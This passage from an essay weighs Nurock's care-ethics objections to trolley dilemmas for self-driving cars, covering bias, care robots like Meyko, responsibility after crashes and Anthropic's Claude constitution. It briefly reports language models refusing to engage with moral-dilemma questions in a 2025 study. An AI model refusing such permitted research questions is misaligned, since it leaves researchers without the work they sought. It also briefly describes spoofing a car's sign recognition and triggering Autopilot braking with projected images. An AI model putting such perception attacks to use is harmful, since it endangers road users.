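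To address secrecy and hacking, the committee mostly recommends practical measures. It wants designs that users and certification bodies can inspect, protection for every component, and no machine learning while the car is in use. It also describes an experiment in which researchers flashed a speed-limit sign on a video billboard for a fraction of a second, and a car's recognition system accepted it. The same researchers triggered emergency braking in Tesla's Autopilot by briefly projecting images of vehicles or pedestrians onto the road. None of these attacks required the car to rank lives. A ranking would give hackers one more thing to alter, but someone who controls what a car detects can already do a great deal of harm.

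Trolley cases might even help to expose a hidden ranking. An inspector could run the software through thousands of simulated crashes that differ only in a pedestrian's age, then check whether the car's behaviour changes. The inspector would need to know only that age should make no difference, not whom the car ought to hit. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have some proper uses in machine ethics, and this looks like one of them.

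### What forced choices teach

Nurock also objects to what these dilemmas may do to people. In the 2019 chapter, she writes that they schematise moral life in an immoral way by forcing unacceptable and unrealistic choices on us, and that they may change how we understand morality. In 2020, she adds that building them into machines could reinforce the either-or thinking that already dominates society.

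This is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers could test it. They could randomly assign people to play the Moral Machine or do an unrelated task, then give everyone an open-ended problem like Heinz's a few weeks later. If Nurock is right, the players should propose fewer solutions like Amy's. Nurock cites no such experiment. The Moral Machine's creators did test whether exposure to these dilemmas makes people more hostile to self-driving cars and found no evidence that it does, but people could trust the cars and still come away with a cruder idea of morality. There is also some reason to doubt that one session would do much damage, because some visitors to the older Moral Sense Test brought up third options even though the stories were meant to exclude them.

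Researchers may be more at risk than the public because they work with the same dilemmas for years. LaCroix fears that if their field accepts dilemmas as a standard test, they will gradually lose sight of what the test measures. Recent studies of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have had mixed results.

*SimBench* (2025) avoids the mistake because it tests how well these models simulate human behaviour. It instructs the model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website. In one question, a car with failed brakes can go straight on and kill a woman, a boy and a girl, or swerve and kill a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. The correct answer is what the original participants chose, with their answers grouped by country.

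In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the researchers asked models for the moral course of action. In early tests the models often refused to engage, which the researchers attributed to built-in safety mechanisms. Refusals are a nuisance for anyone collecting data, much as Amy's replies were for Kohlberg's interviewer. Unlike a model that merely declines to answer, though, Amy suggested another way to get the drug.

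*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily the numbers could mislead. The researchers gave models 10,000 scenarios, or 5,000 for the slower reasoning models, and estimated the effects of the same nine factors in the same way as the original study. They then compared each model's nine effects, *m*, with the human ones, *h*, by calculating the distance between them:

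d = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A smaller distance means closer agreement with human preferences, which is how the researchers describe it. A model that followed the German rule and ignored age would have an age effect of 0. The Moral Machine's human estimate was 0.49, so this difference alone would put the model at least 0.49 away from the human answers. Treating executives and homeless people alike would move it further away. An otherwise identical model that shared the public's preference for executives would score better, and anyone who mistook the score for a measure of ethics would have to call that model more ethical.

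## What happens to care and responsibility when ethics is put into code?

Nurock fears that ranking an executive's life above a homeless person's, which sounds prejudiced when a person does it, would pass for impartial if a machine did it. She calls this danger the artificialisation of ethics. She also thinks that handing moral choices to machines puts freedom, care and responsibility at risk.

### How a habit comes to look impartial

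Nurock borrows from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used the word "naturalisation" for the way domination settles into people's habits of thought until it seems both normal and biological. People forget that the arrangement has a history and see it as part of what men and women are. She argues that code can add another layer, in four steps:

1. People who live with a hierarchy, such as that of men over women, come to see it as natural.
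2. Designers build the same hierarchy into a machine, often without meaning to.
3. Because people think of machines as neutral, they take the machine's behaviour to be impartial and therefore morally good.
4. People change their own behaviour to suit the machine, which entrenches the hierarchy further.

Nurock's example of people adapting to a machine is speech recognition in cars. Some hands-free calling systems worked properly only for men. According to Nurock, Tom Schalk, a vice-president of the supplier ATX, suggested training sessions to teach women to speak louder into the microphone. She argues that his suggestion assumes that a voice giving orders is a man's voice and that people should adapt to technology.

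One supplier's remark, from a 2011 news report, is weak evidence for a general process. Women would have had to raise their voices to make the system work whether or not anyone thought it impartial. More recordings of women would probably have fixed much of the fault, but Nurock considers that kind of remedy insufficient.

She wants designers to correct biased data, but she calls the problem structural because better data would not change how designers frame the task. The Moral Machine is a clearer example of this than the microphone. Even if its creators had recruited a representative sample, half of it women, every visitor would still have had to choose between two sets of deaths.

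Nurock doubts that hiring more women alone will change the framing, partly because of the history of computing. Women worked on ENIAC, an American computer begun in 1943, but official photographs and press releases left them out, and men took over the field as its prestige grew. She argues that if schools push girls towards the "hard" sciences while still looking down on the "soft" ones, they let some women into the more prestigious fields but keep the old ranking.

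In *Véhicules autonomes et biais algorithmiques* (2021), the French philosopher Marc-Antoine Pencolé gives stronger evidence that bias can survive an attempt to remove it. He discusses COMPAS, software that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers said they had left race out, but the software learned from other facts that vary with race, such as where people live, and Black defendants still fared worse. This supports Nurock's view that the problem can lie deeper than a faulty dataset, though its source here is an unequal society rather than the form of a question.

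### Meyko and the two kinds of care

Nurock accepts that machines can take over some of the work of caring for people, such as reminding them to take medicine, but she denies that machines can care about anyone. Her main example is Meyko, a French robot for children aged three to twelve who have a chronic illness. It reminds them of their treatment and lets parents check that they have taken their medicine. Its makers say it relieves the weariness of long-term care.

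Nurock compares Meyko with Robin, a British robot that behaves like a toddler with type 1 diabetes. Children can identify with Robin and practise what they know about the illness. Meyko does part of the parents' job. A child may take the medicine "to please" Meyko, which has no concern for the child, and may mistake its program for the parents' concern. Nurock thinks this confusion is easy because people often look after someone because they care about them.

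She adds that such devices currently support parents without replacing them, although Meyko comes close to doing so. In *A.I. doesn't care*, his Ethics of Care review of her 2025 book, Richard Brons reports that Nurock goes further there, arguing that the robot doesn't even pretend to care, since it only executes a program. She argues that the child does the pretending, and that designers exploit children's readiness to see concern in faces and words. She worries that children who grow up with such machines may develop less empathy.

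Nurock's 2020 article cites no study of children who use Meyko, so the confusion is plausible but unproven. Children have always attributed feelings to stuffed animals and still known who their parents were. A robot that talks and takes over a parental task may be different. But a parent who sets it up each morning could also be expressing concern through it, as parents do when they put a note in a lunchbox.

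Research on other robots gives Nurock's limit some support. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, describes trials of QT, a child-sized robot for autism therapy. After several sessions, children made more eye contact and took more turns with their human therapists, who stayed in the room throughout. Companion robots for older adults improved mood in the short term, but a pilot study suggested that loneliness might increase once researchers took the robots away. That result is ambiguous, because people might feel lonelier after losing a robot that had been helping them.

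### Who answers for the car?

In *Généalogie de la morale automatisée*, Nurock says the central problem with automating morality is that it denies free will. A person who pulls the lever could have done otherwise, so others can hold her responsible, and she may feel guilty for years. A car only runs its software. Nurock concludes that automation destroys both responsibility and this lingering guilt, or moral residue.

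Nurock calls the phrase "autonomous machine" misleading because autonomy, in the philosophical sense, means giving oneself one's own law, whereas a car's rules come from people. Engineers usually mean only that the car drives without someone steering it. She worries that the word hides a loss of human autonomy, as people stop making the choices themselves.

Nurock's conclusion about responsibility is too strong. The engineers who decide how much room a car leaves a cyclist have free will, and far more time to think than a driver does. Automation moves the decision earlier and spreads it among more people. This can make it unclear who is responsible, as it did after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. The Uber test car's software detected her six seconds before impact, according to the crash investigators Parks cites, but its designers had suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver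 intervened. The driver wasn't paying enough attention. Parks concludes that nobody was in a position to notice Herzberg's need and respond to it. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Legislators can assign responsibility more deliberately. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to regulators for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but must take over when the car gives a proper warning. If a journey needs no one in that seat, a licensed operator oversees it. The company can lose its authorisation, and commits an offence if it withholds certain safety information.

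Parks also looks to the European Union's AI Act, whose record-keeping duties could help investigators reconstruct a crash and find someone to explain it. But most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

Nurock still has a point about moral residue, because paying a fine is different from feeling guilt. An engineer may grieve over a death on the road, but she will struggle to say when she chose it.

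According to Brons, Nurock proposes what she calls relational responsibility in the 2025 book. She borrows the American political theorist Iris Marion Young's distinction between guilt, which concerns a past wrong, and responsibility, which commits people to preventing future harm. She fears that companies and other groups will otherwise pass responsibility along until nobody has it. The British Act similarly provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. But a bereaved family will also want to know who was at fault, and Young herself did not propose abolishing blame.

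### The questions the Moral Machine leaves out

Nurock's 2025 book also describes an "artificialist fallacy", which Brons summarises as the belief that whatever is technologically possible is therefore good or inevitable. This differs from Nurock's 2020 worry that people will take coded values to be impartial. Nurock has also used the name "artificialistic fallacy", which another author uses for the mistake of justifying a technology's influence by the fact that it already exists.

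Applied to self-driving cars, the three mistakes are:

- **Nurock in 2020:** software ranks the victims, so the ranking must be fair.
- **Nurock in 2025:** engineers can build these cars, so people should welcome them, or at least cannot stop them.
- **The other author:** the cars are already on the road, so their influence is justified.

Pencolé makes a criticism of the Moral Machine similar to the 2025 one. He argues that its creators assumed self-driving cars were good because they expected them to cause fewer accidents, and then treated public reluctance as a psychological obstacle. Saving many lives would be a serious reason to want the cars, but it wouldn't settle where they should drive, how fast, or who should bear the remaining risk. The site gave visitors no way to answer those questions.

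Dumouchel, who called the experiment a market survey, also rejects the idea that letting automated systems make lethal "decisions" is radically new. A landmine, for example, kills without anyone choosing the victim at the time. On this view, self-driving cars belong with other dangerous technologies that governments already have to regulate. Dumouchel then turns to political and legal proposals.

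Pencolé also gives a better account than Nurock of how coded values could become entrenched. Suppose cars across a country gave less weight to the lives of old or overweight people. Parents would find it harder to teach their children that all lives have equal value when the cars around them were programmed to rank lives. People would get used to the ranking even if they didn't believe the software was impartial. The same process could strengthen a good rule, such as equal treatment.

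He differs from Nurock about what should follow. Drawing on Hegel, he compares programming a car to setting a fine. Ethics can rule out sums that are far too high or too low, but it cannot fix the exact amount, so somebody still has to decide. He rules out all the rankings derived from the Moral Machine's results. When the number of deaths would be the same either way, he favours leaving the choice of victim to chance.

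### Can care ethics guide an engineer?

In the 2025 book, Nurock proposes "ethics by design". According to Brons, she wants designers to think about ethics at every stage instead of trying to limit the damage at the end. They should ask whether a technology encourages relationships or mere connections, and how it treats vulnerable people.

Pencolé is more sceptical of ethics by design. In his account of COMPAS, one idea of justice is to prevent as many repeat offences as possible while jailing as few people as possible. This conflicts with a second idea, that each person should be judged by their own acts and not by their group. He argues that no technical method satisfies both, so designers can only make clear which values they have chosen, which would still be better than hiding the choice.

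Parks gives engineers more guidance. Adapting Joan Tronto's account of care, Parks asks who notices a need, who takes responsibility for it, whether the system is competent to meet it, and whether the people affected can report back. For a car overtaking a cyclist beside a truck, these questions suggest detecting a wobbling bicycle early, naming the team that decides how much space the car leaves, and giving cyclists a way to report close passes. They do not determine how the team should weigh cyclists' deaths against passengers' deaths.

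Parks also tests whether the caring relationship could continue without the AI, even if less efficiently. Meyko passes if the parents could still remind the child. The test is harder to apply to a driverless car, because without the software nobody is driving.

Parks also suggests asking passengers in advance whether the car should protect its occupants or minimise overall harm. This seeks the passengers' consent but not the pedestrians'. It could even produce the car Nurock fears, one that saves its occupants whatever happens to others. Parks notes elsewhere in the article that the risks of these vehicles often fall on pedestrians, cyclists and couriers.

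A larger attempt to design with care is Civic AI, a project by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes building attentiveness and solidarity into both the design and the governance of AI. Tang (2026) recounts how citizens drew up measures against online scams, with 85% endorsing the main package. Advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year, although the measures were also enforceable, so care may not explain the whole drop.

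The Civic AI project turns care into requirements that a machine can check. It does not require machines to feel care, which fits Nurock's distinction. The requirements make care usable for engineers, but they also risk the artificialisation Nurock warns about, since people could come to treat one checklist as the neutral definition of care. The project's developers admit that the translation is imperfect and plan to keep adjusting it.

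### Machines that learn

Most of Nurock's critique concerns binary rules, but today's language models do not work from a list of such rules. She mentions learning only in passing. In 2019 she grants that an AI may develop its rules by "learning", but denies that it sets them independently. In 2020 she says that code can entrench old habits, even if deep learning, which trains software on examples, might seem to prevent this.

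Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new set of principles for them in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, including to generate example texts and rank answers. Anthropic says in *Claude's constitution* that it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which it reserves mainly for cases where mistakes would have very serious consequences or people could exploit a lack of firm commitments. In one of its examples, reported by The Decoder, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might become more concerned with following the rule than with helping. Nurock could have used the same example against automated morality.

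Her objection to binary rules therefore does not apply to this kind of system, but artificialisation remains possible. A writer for Lawfare calls the document "Aristotelian to its core", which means one ethical tradition shapes the answers of a widely used product. Anthropic has published its principles and denies that they are a fixed set of correct values, so critics can challenge them. Users who never read them may still take the answers as neutral advice.

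Responsibility is harder to trace when a model is trained, because an inspector can't find its judgement in a single line of code, as they might find a programmed ranking of victims in a car's software. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. But Anthropic still chose the principles and the training, so the model's flexibility does not excuse the company.

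Nurock's argument about autonomy needs more work. If values from outside ruled out autonomy, children could never become autonomous, since they learn their values from parents and teachers. Rawls, whose account she draws on, holds that people acquire a sense of justice this way. She would need to show that trained models lack something else, such as the ability to question what they have learned or to care about acting justly.

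Anthropic says it wants Claude to have "genuine care and ethical motivation", whereas Nurock says no machine can care about anyone. Neither Anthropic's stated aim nor Nurock's discussion of Meyko, a much simpler machine, settles whether Claude could. If she is right, a fluent model could make the child's confusion worse, because it can respond to a child's fears at length.

Green, Macaskill and Steffeney share her doubts in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*. They warn that companies may borrow the moral authority of caregivers while serving their own interests, and that people may gradually expect less human contact from care. They also argue that caring for someone often means discouraging them from using such a system, which a company has little incentive to do if it profits from keeping them talking.
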